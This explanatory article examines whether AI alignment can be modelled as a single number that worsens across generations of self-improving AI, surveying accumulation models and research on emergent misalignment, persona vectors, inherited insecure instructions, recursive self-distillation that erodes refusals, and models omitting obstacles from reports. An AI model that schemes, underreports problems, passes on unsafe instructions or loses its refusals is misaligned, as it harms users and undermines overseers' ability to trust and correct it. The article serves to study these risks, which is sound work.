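# Can AI alignment be modelled as a single number that loses accuracy with each generation?

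## What accumulation models say and what they assume

In the study of AI risk, an accumulation model describes a chain of AI systems in which each system, called a generation, trains, designs or checks the next. Each generation inherits the alignment errors of the one before it and adds some of its own. Alignment here means the match between what an AI system pursues and what the people responsible for it want it to pursue. Many accumulation models are also single-number models, which describe the alignment of a whole system by one quantity, such as "99% aligned", and calculate how it changes over ten, fifty or a thousand generations.

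Modelling alignment as a single number with an update rule is appealing largely because it reduces a very hard problem to simple arithmetic. But the result can be alarming or mild depending on the rule, and a phrase like "a 1% error per generation" could describe several largely unrelated rules.

### How much of the chain exists

*When AI builds itself*, written by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark for the Anthropic Institute in June 2026, uses the term recursive self-improvement for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Favaro and Clark write that this has not happened yet, and they do not treat it as inevitable. AI already does parts of the work. As of May 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Another instance of Claude checks proposed changes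 for bugs before they are merged.

Claude has also worked on alignment research. In one project, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The floor was the weak supervisor's performance alone, and the ceiling was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97%. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

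According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), the evaluation nonprofit METR has since estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR's researchers credited much of the speed-up to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the basis for METR's conclusions. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as showing that the company has already met it.

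Speed matters in an accumulation model because it can fit more generations into the same calendar time. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) has a formal result of this kind. In its model, AI types compete to reproduce, and alignment is in itself a disadvantage. If people reward aligned and unaligned systems alike after the period of human control ends, aligned types lose ground on average, and they lose it faster the more AI generations there are per human generation.

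Favaro and Clark call the fate of alignment under full recursive self-improvement one of the things they are least certain about. The rare misalignment in today's models, they write, "could compound as the models build their successors", becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. Alternatively, models might be aligned enough, and good enough at research, to find solutions that people have not reached, or wise enough to halt development if they cannot. People might also fail to build the tools they need to tell which of these trends they are on. "Compound" is a term from interest calculations, but Favaro and Clark give no formula and do not say what compounds, although "more frequent" suggests a rate of bad behaviour rather than a distance between two sets of values.

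*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the process more explicitly. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers to align Agent N+1, then estimate the probability that it is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, and it joins the workforce that assesses Agent N+2. Each generation therefore passes on evidence as well as values. Bowkis and colleagues worry mostly about the evidence. They argue that the assessments could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is scheming.

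Researchers have already produced an inherited fault on a small scale. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which a "meta-agent" rewrites both a task-performing agent and its own method of improvement. Roesner and Kohno contaminated the benchmark with tasks that used self-signed security certificates, and the meta-agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless new tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

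*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes this sort of inheritance from error accumulation, in which later updates build on earlier mistakes. For example, an inaccurate summary becomes the basis for a reusable skill, and the skill's apparent success then reinforces the inaccuracy. There is little data on either process over long sequences. Pu and colleagues found that studies of systems that reuse their own improvement methods focus more on capability gains than on whether constraints survive.

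### The argument for trusting successors step by step

The optimistic case for a chain depends on each step being small. The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In the essay's reconstruction, the book argues that developers can train AI only on tasks they can grade, in settings where it cannot cause a disaster, and that nobody can predict how it will behave once it is far more intelligent and has options that never came up in training.

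Part of the essay's reply is that no single system has to take that leap. Developers first make AI agents about as capable as human researchers and trustworthy enough to do research. These agents might then start by trying to "build a slightly more capable successor that can still be trusted", and the successor does the same. Because each generation only has to align one slightly smarter than itself, its task does not obviously become harder as capabilities grow. Bowkis and colleagues doubt the plan but describe its central hope in nearly the same way, saying that if the capability gap stays small, Agent N can do the research needed to align Agent N+1.

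A second version of the argument starts from a weaker assumption. Suppose an agent reliably follows instructions on research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months. Developers ask it to build a system they can trust with 24-month tasks, then ask that system to build one they can trust with work in other fields, and so on. This works only if building the 24-month system is itself a 12-month task. The essay suggests two ways a weaker agent could train a stronger one. Many 12-month agents could jointly grade one 24-month agent, or the trainers could withhold answers they already know, such as those to forecasting questions about past events, and have the trainee work them out.

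An obvious objection is that this splits one huge change of circumstances into many small ones without making the problem any easier. The essay argues in reply that the labour available for oversight grows along with the capability of the systems being overseen. Commenters also objected that the argument assumes a trustworthy first agent, and so assumes much of what it is meant to show. The author replied that people do have to align some system themselves, but that it need not be much smarter than they are.

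Accumulation models challenge a different step of the argument. Even if the first agent is trustworthy and every later step goes almost perfectly, "can still be trusted" means, at each step, "can be trusted very nearly as much as its predecessor". That limits the change across one generation, but the conclusion is about the change across all of them. To get from one to the other, both the optimist and the pessimist need a premise about how small changes combine, and accumulation models are attempts to state that premise.

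### Reward, policy, regret and distribution shift

Descriptions of accumulation models use terms mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or step, and so represents what an agent is trying to achieve. A policy determines what the agent does in each situation.

Regret is how much value, by the true standard, is lost by acting on a different standard. Let R be the reward function that people really want and R′ the slightly wrong one that an AI has inherited. Write V(π) for the average total reward that policy π earns as measured by R. Then

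regret = V(best policy for R) − V(best policy for R′).

If the best available plan is worth 100 by people's standard, and the plan that looks best by the AI's standard is worth 97 by people's, the regret is 3.

Distribution shift is a change in how often each kind of situation occurs, for example between testing and use. The essay on trusting successors describes an extreme case in which developers train agents on tightly constrained coding tasks under close oversight, then give the same agents sweeping powers and the instruction to "prevent takeover".

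### Three elementary models

In the simplest accumulation model, each generation either fails or does not, with no degrees of misalignment. If no earlier generation has failed, the chance of failure is the same number p every time. The chance of getting through two generations without a failure is therefore (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance of getting through n is (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.01, the chance of no failure is 60.5% after 50 generations and drops below half at generation 69.

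The same curve appears in work on how reliably AI agents finish long tasks. *On economics of A S I agents* summarises an analysis by Toby Ord in which an agent has a constant risk of failure per unit of working time. If an agent completes a one-hour task half the time, it would complete a two-hour task about 25% of the time and a four-hour task about 6%. Ord compared the pattern to radioactive decay.

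The second model replaces failure with the distance between two points in a space, one representing a system's values and the other the values people want. This distance is the alignment error. The chain starts with no error, and each generation moves a distance e further away in the same direction, so the total error after n generations is ne. For e = 0.01 and n = 50, the total is 0.50. This is the worst case for steps of that size, since 50 steps of length 0.01 cannot end more than 0.50 from the start.

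In the third model the steps have the same length, but their directions are random and independent, so some of them partly cancel. The squared length of the total displacement has one term for each step, equal to e², and one cross term for each pair of steps, which depends on the angle between them. Because the directions are random, the cross terms are negative as often as positive and average to zero. That leaves an average squared distance of ne², so the typical distance is e√n. Fifty steps of 0.01 give 0.01 × 7.07, or about 0.07. The error repeats in the second model and scatters in the third. Statisticians call these two kinds of error bias and variance, and Anthropic's alignment researchers have used the distinction to sort the mistakes of current AI models.

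Here are all three with "1% error", for chains of several lengths:

| Generations (n) | Chance of no failure, (1 − p)^n | Total error, same direction, ne | Typical total error, random directions, e√n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 60.5% | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 5.00 | 0.22 |

The columns answer different questions, so they should not be read as more and less pessimistic answers to the same one. The chance of no failure is a probability. The 60.5% of chains without a failure have no misalignment at all, and the model does not measure how misaligned the other 39.5% are. The other two columns are distances, and a distance of 0.50 can't be classed as a success or a failure until somebody decides how far is too far. Distances also have no fixed maximum, unlike probabilities, so the 1.00 in the same-direction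 column does not mean "completely misaligned", and the value below it is 5.00. If the limit were 0.50, the same-direction model would reach it at generation 50 and the random-direction model would typically reach it at generation 2,500.

Probabilities and distances are easy to confuse partly because they can give the same figure, even though they are unrelated quantities. Over fifty generations, a 0.01 chance of failure in each adds up to 0.50, which is an upper bound on the chance of at least one failure (the union bound). A distance of 0.01 per generation also adds up to 0.50.

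The modeller also has to choose what n counts. Pu and colleagues count persistent changes to a system's prompts, memories and tools as self-improvement, along with changes to the model itself, so one generation may contain many updates. Suppose a modeller splits each generation into ten updates and divides the 1% equally among them, giving 0.001 each. The straight-line total stays at 0.50 and the chance of no failure hardly changes (60.6%). The random-direction total falls from 0.07 to 0.02, even though the AI systems are the same.

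Published models differ just as much in how they define alignment. *SAHOO* (2026), a framework for safeguarding alignment during self-improvement, gives each cycle a drift score that measures how far the current model has moved from the initial one. The comparison is with the initial model rather than the preceding one so that noise between cycles cannot mask a slow trend. Because the score doesn't measure distance from what people want, a chain that began misaligned and never changed would show no drift.

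In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal built two toy models to explore their Alignment Drift Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, an aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed and unreliable tests. One model tracks the share of aligned agents in a population of 10,000. The other treats alignment as one of four adjustable parameters of a single system, and training occasionally lowers it by a tiny amount. Both include some error correction, which the three elementary models lack. Clymer and colleagues guess that the hypothesis is either inaccurate or unproblematic in practice.

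### What has to hold

Anyone who goes from "1% per generation" to a forecast about the end of a chain relies on most or all of these assumptions:

1. Alignment is one quantity. Two systems with the same score are interchangeable as far as the model goes, whatever their errors are about.
2. There is a meaningful distance between one set of values and another. The straight-line and random-direction models both need this, and they need directions too, or "the same way" and "a random way" have no sense. The constant-chance model can do without a distance but needs a sharp line between a generation that has failed and one that has not.
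3. Loss is proportional to distance. A reader who sees a total error of 0.07 and thinks of a 7% loss of value has assumed that regret grows in step with distance, and at a rate of one to one.
4. Errors are visible in testing. The 1% has to come from somewhere, in practice from tests of one generation before it goes to work on the next, and the situations in the tests have to stand in for the situations in use. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers measure proxies for alignment, such as honesty evaluations, so the proxies have to track the real thing as well.
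5. A fixed rule combines the errors. The value of p or e is the same at generation 50 as at generation 1, the steps are independent throughout or aligned throughout, and no generation repairs what it inherited.

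## Choosing what the number measures and testing whether one is enough

The modeller has to define what the number measures before anyone can check whether alignment is one quantity. "99% aligned" might mean a 99% chance that a system is aligned, good behaviour on 99% of test questions, or a loss of 1% of the value people could have had. The same chain of systems could do well on one of these measures and very badly on another.

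### Five candidates

The number could be the probability that a system is aligned, which is roughly what each generation helps to estimate about the next in the process that Bowkis and colleagues describe. But this probability depends on the assessors' evidence as well as on the system, so a better test can change it even if the system stays the same. It also requires a line between aligned and misaligned, and researchers have not agreed where to draw it. Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, calls an AI agent sufficiently safe if it has few enough harmful malfunctions across a wide enough range of intended uses, where what counts as "enough" depends on the context. According to Transformer's article *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, alignment researchers know of no public benchmark for whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research independently. Even with an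 agreed line, the probability would not measure how severe the misalignment is. A system that exaggerates its test results and a system that plans a coup could both count as misaligned.

The rate of bad behaviour on a test is much easier to obtain, and most of the experiments below report one. It doesn't measure how serious each failure is or how often the tested situations come up in real use, and it can also depend on trivial details of the questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) added random fragments of text to the end of eight questions and put them to models that harmful training had made misaligned. The additions hardly changed what the questions meant, but the "evilness" scores for a single question varied by an average of 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model.

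If the number measured the distance between the system's values and the values people want it to have, it would describe the system itself rather than its answers to a particular test. The modeller would need to know both sets of values and have a rule for calculating the distance between them. The number still wouldn't measure how much harm the difference does.

Expected loss reflects both the severity and the frequency of losses. To calculate it, the modeller multiplies the loss in each situation by the chance of that situation and adds up the results. This requires a true standard of value and a list of future situations with their probabilities, and developers have neither. Expected loss is also the same for a certain loss of 1% of all value and a 1% chance of losing everything. The difference matters a great deal in a chain of generations, because people can correct the next generation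 after a 1% loss but may not be able to after a total one.

Finally, a composite index is a weighted sum of several measurements. Developers can calculate one today, but someone has to choose the measurements and their weights.

Even with better measurement, someone would still have to choose how much weight to give each aim of alignment. Baum argues that these aims include safety, ethics, legality and doing what the user asked, and that they can conflict even when everyone agrees about ethics. In Baum's thought experiment, philosophers discover the correct moral theory and engineers build it into household robots. A family sends its robot to do the weekly shopping, but it never comes back because the theory requires it to help the world's poorest people instead. The robot is perfectly ethical but doesn't do what the family asked, so its overall score depends on how the scorer weights those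 two aims.

### A worked example: the Goal Drift Index

*SAHOO*, the framework that measures drift from an initial model, shows how an index works in practice. Its test system was Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, which repeatedly revised its answers to 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness, for up to 20 cycles. The drift score, called the Goal Drift Index, has four components:

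| Component | What it compares with the initial model | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic | Meaning of the answer, as the angle between two embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) | 0.38 |
| Distributional | Spread of recent answers' embeddings | 0.29 |
| Structural | Layout, such as length, number of lines and use of code blocks | 0.21 |
| Lexical | How often each word appears | 0.12 |

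The index is the weighted sum of the four. To set the weights, experts labelled a set of calibration answers as substantially drifted or not, and a fitting procedure looked for the weights that best separated the two groups. The procedure also set a warning threshold of 0.44. The index therefore predicts whether these experts would say that an answer had changed a lot, not whether the change was bad. The calibration set was also tiny, and the paper gives its size as six tasks in one place and 18 in another.

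The weights can also have strange consequences. If every layout feature at least doubles, the structural component reaches its maximum of 1 and adds 0.21 to the index. The semantic component is 0.5 when the new answer's embedding is at right angles to the old one, which is about what two unrelated texts would give, and this adds 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.19. On these two components, then, reformatting an answer counts for slightly more than replacing it with something irrelevant. (An irrelevant answer would probably raise the distributional component too.)

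By contrast, a false sentence can use nearly the same words, layout and subject as a true one, so fabrication may hardly register. The results fit this:

| Task type | Mean index | Constraint violations | Improvement in quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 0.320 | 0 | 18.3% |
| Mathematics | 0.330 | 0 | 16.8% |
| Truthfulness | 0.354 | 170 | 3.8% |

The truthfulness tasks had 170 violations, including 91 fabrications and 48 overconfident answers, while the other two task types had none. Yet the index values for the three task types are within 0.034 of each other, much less than the standard deviation of about 0.12 within each type, and all three are well below the threshold. The violations are visible only because *SAHOO* counts them separately from the index.

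The index also rises when a model improves, because replacing a wrong answer with a right one changes the answer's meaning and so counts as drift. Another of the framework's measures divides the gain in quality by the drift, which treats all drift as harmful.

### Testing whether the parts move together

One number can replace several measurements if they move together whenever somebody changes the system. A strict test requires them to move in fixed proportions. If one update raises harmful compliance by 10 percentage points and lying by 5, an update that raises harmful compliance by 20 points should raise lying by 10. This test is bound to fail near the top of the scale because rates cannot exceed 100%. A fairer test compares only how systems rank on each measurement. If two measurements both rise whenever a single underlying quantity rises, a system that is worse than another on one measurement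 cannot be better on the other. If the ranking reverses by more than the noise, a single quantity cannot fully account for both measurements.

Two measures that correlate across different systems may not move together when one system changes. Among adults, height and weight tend to go together, but a diet changes weight and leaves height alone. An accumulation model describes changes, so it needs evidence from the same system before and after a change. Most of the available statistics compare finished models instead.

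The strongest of these results in favour of a single number come from *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026). Petrova and Burden tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as flattery, manipulation and sabotage, and an AI judge scored each response from 1 to 5. They found that 95.3% of the correlations between behaviours were positive. The single weighted combination of scores that best separated the models accounted for 60.2% of the variation between them, and the next best accounted for only 7.8%. Self-preservation was the one behaviour that did not fit, but its correlation with the main combination was −0.11, which is close enough to zero that it is safer to call it unrelated than opposed.

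This general factor had a correlation of 0.72 with an index of general ability, so about half of its variation could reflect how capable the models are. The pattern may also be unstable, because there were fewer models than behaviours.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They collected responses from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and looked for underlying factors in the 134 with complete scores. Their method, taken from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. One factor explained 47% of the variation and fitted the data badly. Three factors explained 77%: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles requests that are harmful only in context. Truthfulness and strictness were almost uncorrelated (0.01). It was unclear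 whether two factors or three fitted better, but the evidence against a single factor was clear.

The choice of tests probably explains part of the disagreement. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, on which a model loses marks for refusing. Scores on it fell as scores on two of the standard refusal benchmarks rose, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A model could therefore raise its average safety score by refusing more requests of every kind. Petrova and Burden's judge gave top marks only to responses that were both appropriate and helpful, so each score already combined caution and usefulness before the analysis started.

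One number may be enough to measure something narrower than alignment, such as how reliably a model refuses harmful requests. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analyses refusals of different kinds of harmful request in the MultiJail dataset and finds one dominant factor, about seven times as large as the next. So a model that refuses one kind tends to refuse the others. But the score still depends on the language. Claude and GPT models were generally safer in English than in other languages, while the reverse was true of Grok and DeepSeek models.

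None of these studies altered a model and measured which behaviours changed. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that scores could rise together simply because developers apply similar training to many behaviours at once. In that case, an update that damaged one behaviour might not damage the others.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The best evidence that behaviours change together comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Afterwards, it sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, so the apparent intention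 behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

The measured misalignment rate depends on which questions are used. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions but in 6% on 48 preregistered questions. Either figure could be used as the starting rate in an accumulation model.

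Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) then looked for a common cause inside the models. They recorded a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text, and subtracted the average for aligned answers from the average for misaligned ones. The result is a direction in the space of activations. They repeated this for models trained on different harmful data, such as bad medical advice or risky financial advice, and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. According to Li and colleagues, most of the similarities were above 0.8. Soligo and colleagues also used a direction from one model to suppress misbehaviour in another.

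Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) obtained similar directions, which they call persona vectors, without harmful training, by comparing a model's activations under an instruction to be evil with those under an instruction to be kind. They found that narrow harmful training shifted models along these vectors, and they used this shift to explain emergent misalignment.

Two studies from 2026 go further by intervening on the shared structure. Nadaf gave an untrained copy of a 14-billion-parameter model the same text twice, once with an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once with one that described the speaker as careful. Because the text was identical, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. For each of four unrelated subjects, Nadaf kept the four directions, out of 5,120 dimensions, that captured most of this difference. These sets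 of directions overlapped between subjects 657 times as much as random ones would.

Nadaf then removed the shared directions from the activations throughout harmful training. The rate of broad misalignment after training fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the shared directions to the original model, without any harmful training, produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. This is good causal evidence that something shared underlies broad misbehaviour, at least in this model. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in its training data, so the directions may carry more than broad misalignment. There were also several shared directions, so "few dimensions" is more accurate than "one".

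Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared parts of the network instead of shared directions. They gave three copies of a 3-billion-parameter model harmful training on medical advice, financial advice and extreme sports, then ranked the attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text, by how much each pushed activations toward misalignment. Three of the top five were the same in all three models. Haseeb and Tahir next replaced the output of each model's top five with what the original model would have produced:

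| Harmful training | Misaligned answers before | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The reductions are large, but they come from only nine questions with 16 answers each. The medical model kept more than half of its misalignment, which means much of the cause in that model lies outside the five heads.

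### Where the shared direction fails

The training data in that experiment all consisted of requests for advice answered with bad advice. Li and colleagues suspected that much of the apparent agreement between models came from this shared format, so they tested models trained on other kinds of data. Bad medical advice and bad financial advice gave directions with a similarity of 0.77, close to the earlier results. Bad medical advice and insecure code gave −0.04, or practically no relation. When Li and colleagues rewrote the medical content as code, the resulting direction had a similarity of only 0.46 to the original.

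They also tried to repair a model with the bad medical training by removing the misalignment direction found in the model trained on insecure code. The medical model originally gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced the rate to 1.30%, but removing the code-trained model's direction raised it to 15.28%. Assuming one universal scale of misalignment would therefore have led an engineer to use a repair that more than tripled the rate.

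Broad misbehaviour is still uneven across questions. Before any harmful training, Li and colleagues used the original model's activations to measure how far each test question was from the planned training data. After training, answers to more distant questions were less evil, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Instructing a model to act evil did not consistently produce this pattern, which counts against the idea that harmful training simply switches on a general evil character.

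It's hard to say how far this conflicts with Nadaf, who found that code shared the same few directions as the other subjects. Nadaf extracted directions from a model before harmful training, using instructions about the speaker, whereas Li and colleagues extracted theirs from models after such training. Both could be right if models have a common representation of a reckless speaker but different harmful datasets also change other things. Those other changes matter more for an accumulation model, because a chain involves many kinds of training, which may not all push in one direction.

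### Safe answers, unsafe successors

In emergent misalignment experiments, researchers supply the bad examples. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) reports an experiment that is closer to a chain, because each model trains the next, starting from safe answers.

The technique is self-distillation, in which one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a prompt plus some extra text, such as the word "Excellent", and the student sees only the prompt. Training adjusts the student to match the teacher's next-word predictions. In the recursive version, the adjusted student becomes the teacher for the next step. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran an off-policy variant, which trained on the teacher's answers, and an on-policy variant, which trained on the student's.

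They used 20 harmful prompts, all of which the initial models refused or answered safely, and measured the results on two benchmarks that did not include those prompts. SORRY-Bench has 440 unsafe requests, and its score is the share of responses that a judge model classifies as compliance rather than refusal. StrongREJECT has 313 prompts, and its judge rates how harmful each response is from 0 to 1. Its designers wanted to avoid crediting "empty" jailbreaks, in which a model agrees to help but provides nothing useful.

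When off-policy training used "Excellent" as the extra text, compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 14B and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 14B, another open-weight model. For Qwen3, this took six passes through the 20 prompts. "I like owls" had a similar effect, while "Do not help with my request" left the models about as safe as before or safer. Scores on mathematics and instruction-following did not fall, so ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the change.

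The recursion seems to be essential, because compliance did not rise when Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the original model as the teacher throughout. They tentatively suggest that the extra text slightly shifts the probabilities of the first few words of an answer, which usually determine whether a model refuses or helps, and that each round amplifies the shift. The 97% is close to a worst case, because they reported the point in training with the highest combined score on the two benchmarks, after excluding models that had started to produce gibberish.

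Abdel Sadek and colleagues also found that harmful prompts were not necessary. In the on-policy variant with only benign prompts, Qwen3's compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 31% to 53%, but its StrongREJECT score did not rise significantly. They had searched for benign prompts whose training updates would make the model favour the answers of an already misaligned model, and randomly chosen benign prompts had no such effect.

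The split between the two benchmarks doesn't refute a single number by itself. StrongREJECT might respond to the same underlying change but only once it is large, for example if a model starts agreeing to requests before it starts giving detailed help. The order test is more informative, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues' results for mixtures of harmful and random benign prompts make it possible to apply it. These are the figures for Qwen3 14B with off-policy training:

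| Training prompts | SORRY-Bench compliance | StrongREJECT score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (initial model) | 31.1% | 10.6% |
| 15 harmful, 5 benign | 88.3% | 40.7% |
| 10 harmful, 10 benign | 83.6% | 51.9% |
| 5 harmful, 15 benign | 71.7% | 17.9% |

The model trained on 15 harmful prompts is worse than the model trained on 10 by SORRY-Bench but better by StrongREJECT. A single underlying quantity should not produce this reversal. However, each mixture had only one training run, and the StrongREJECT scores varied by several points between samples, so the reversal is only suggestive. There is clearer evidence that compliance and the StrongREJECT score do not rise in fixed proportion. With 10 harmful prompts, compliance rose by about 53 points and the StrongREJECT score by 41. With five, compliance still rose by 41 points, but the StrongREJECT score rose by only 7. Someone who estimated harm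 from compliance alone, using the ratio from the 10-prompt model, would overestimate the harm in the five-prompt model by a factor of more than four.

### How an ordinary update could split the measures

The same problem could arise without anyone trying to damage a model. A developer might compare a new model with its predecessor on simulated workplace tasks and find that the new model takes fewer improper actions but more often fails to mention obstacles, such as a missing file.

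Whether the new model is more aligned than the old one depends on how much weight each kind of failure gets. Suppose improper actions fell from 4% to 2% of tasks and unmentioned obstacles rose from 5% to 8%. Adding the two rates gives 9 for the old model and 10 for the new one, so the new model is less aligned. If an improper action counts three times as much as an unmentioned obstacle, the totals are 17 and 14, and the new model is more aligned.

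The omissions may deserve more weight in a chain than in an ordinary product, because generations that help assess their successors have to report what they could not check. A model that doesn't mention a missing file could also fail to mention a test that never ran.

### Whether values have few dimensions

A more ambitious defence of simple models holds that values themselves have few dimensions. The forum post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that evolution could only influence human motivation through a small number of channels, and that this is why an AI could learn human values at all. Its calculation uses a result by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng about inferring a reward function from expert behaviour. If the reward depends on k features, the following number of demonstrations is enough:

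m = 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k / δ)

Here ε is the acceptable error, δ is the chance of exceeding it, and γ sets how far ahead the expert plans. With the post's values of ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and a horizon of about 100 steps (γ = 0.99), the formula gives about 120 million demonstrations for 10 features and about 21 billion for 1,000. The post concludes that learning complex values would be hopeless. But the formula gives a number of demonstrations that is always sufficient, and fewer might be enough. It shows that the guarantee takes more demonstrations as features are added, but not how many features human values have.

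In the comments, one reader cited emergent misalignment as further evidence, arguing that if one or a few directions control whether a model behaves well across many subjects, the model's understanding of morality must occupy a very small space. Another commenter replied that a model probably also has only one or a few directions for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single number. The direction works, this commenter argued, because the rest of the network already contains the concept. The first reader largely accepted this and suggested instead that a handful of directions, probably fewer than ten, might account for most of the variation in people's judgments of how good actions are.

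That is a reasonable guess, but the two commenters were discussing different things. The number of directions along which training moves a model need not match the amount of information needed to specify its values. The post's evolutionary argument also covers only humans and similar creatures. Because engineers design AI systems, an AI's values may have no such bottleneck, which could make them harder to infer and to keep stable.

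A shared direction therefore summarises one kind of change. If every update in a chain resembled fine-tuning on bad advice, a model's position along the direction could reasonably represent the extent of the damage. For any other kind of update, the modeller would have to test whether the measurements still move together, since Li and colleagues found that data in a different format can produce an unrelated direction.

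## Finding a distance between two sets of values

The straight-line and random-direction models both need a distance between two sets of values, and a common objection is that nobody knows which distance is relevant. Two descriptions of a good outcome may look almost the same to a person but lie far apart in an AI's internal representation of the world, or the reverse. Without an agreed distance, neither "slightly different values" nor a claim about how fast the difference grows has a definite meaning.

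Optimists reply that machine learning is good at finding useful distances. Image classifiers learned to tell when two photographs show the same kind of animal, though nobody wrote a rule for it. Sceptics answer that a model can predict images very well and still group them differently from people, and that such a mismatch would be harder to notice with values. People can check a model's concept of a tree because they mostly agree on what a tree is, but they agree much less about what is valuable.

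The objection is that no natural distance between two sets of values exists, and that nobody could measure one in a real AI. The first claim has a good answer if an agent's values take the form of a reward function, although that answer comes with a condition that causes problems for chains. The second claim is still mostly right.

### Why the obvious distance fails

For a choice among a few outcomes, a reward function is a list of numbers, one for each outcome. The straight-line distance, the obvious way to compare two such lists, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that this distance can be tiny when two reward functions rank the outcomes in opposite orders and huge when they rank them in the same order.

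Suppose an agent chooses among outcomes A, B and C. One reward function gives them 0.01, 0 and −0.01, and its negative gives them −0.01, 0 and 0.01. The distance between the two is only 0.03, but the best outcome under one is the worst under the other. Reward functions that give 1, 0 and −1 and 100, 0 and −100 are 140 apart, but an agent would make the same choices with either.

Reward functions that are close everywhere give each policy a similar total, so the two tiny functions differ little in absolute terms. But the units of a reward function are arbitrary, so the important measure is the share of attainable value that people lose. If an agent pursues the negative of what they want, they lose all of it.

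In a chain, the straight-line distance could easily give a false alarm. If each generation multiplied all of its predecessor's rewards by 1.01, the distance from the original would grow steadily, reaching 64% of the length of the original reward vector after 50 generations, even though every generation would behave the same way.

Skalse and colleagues also consider two ways to evaluate a reward function without a distance. Developers could compare the AI's reward function with the true one on a sample of situations, but an agent that pursues a reward function changes which situations come up. They could instead train an agent on the AI's reward function and score its behaviour by the true one, but this takes a lot of computation, and a bad score could result from either the reward function or the training.

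### Building a distance from rankings

Skalse and colleagues propose a distance based on how reward functions rank policies. If two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, an agent has no reason to act differently under one than the other, so the distance between them should be zero.

The ranking depends on the environment. An environment consists of the possible states of the world, the actions the agent can take, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and a discount factor γ. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives one step later is worth 9 now.

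In a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when some combination of these changes turns one into the other:

- **Rescaling.** Multiply every reward by the same positive number.
- **Moving reward in time.** An agent might receive an extra 9 for entering a room and pay back 10 when it leaves on the next step. With γ = 0.9 it gains nothing overall. The general form, potential shaping, gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any path these terms cancel until only −Φ of the starting state remains, which is the same for every policy.
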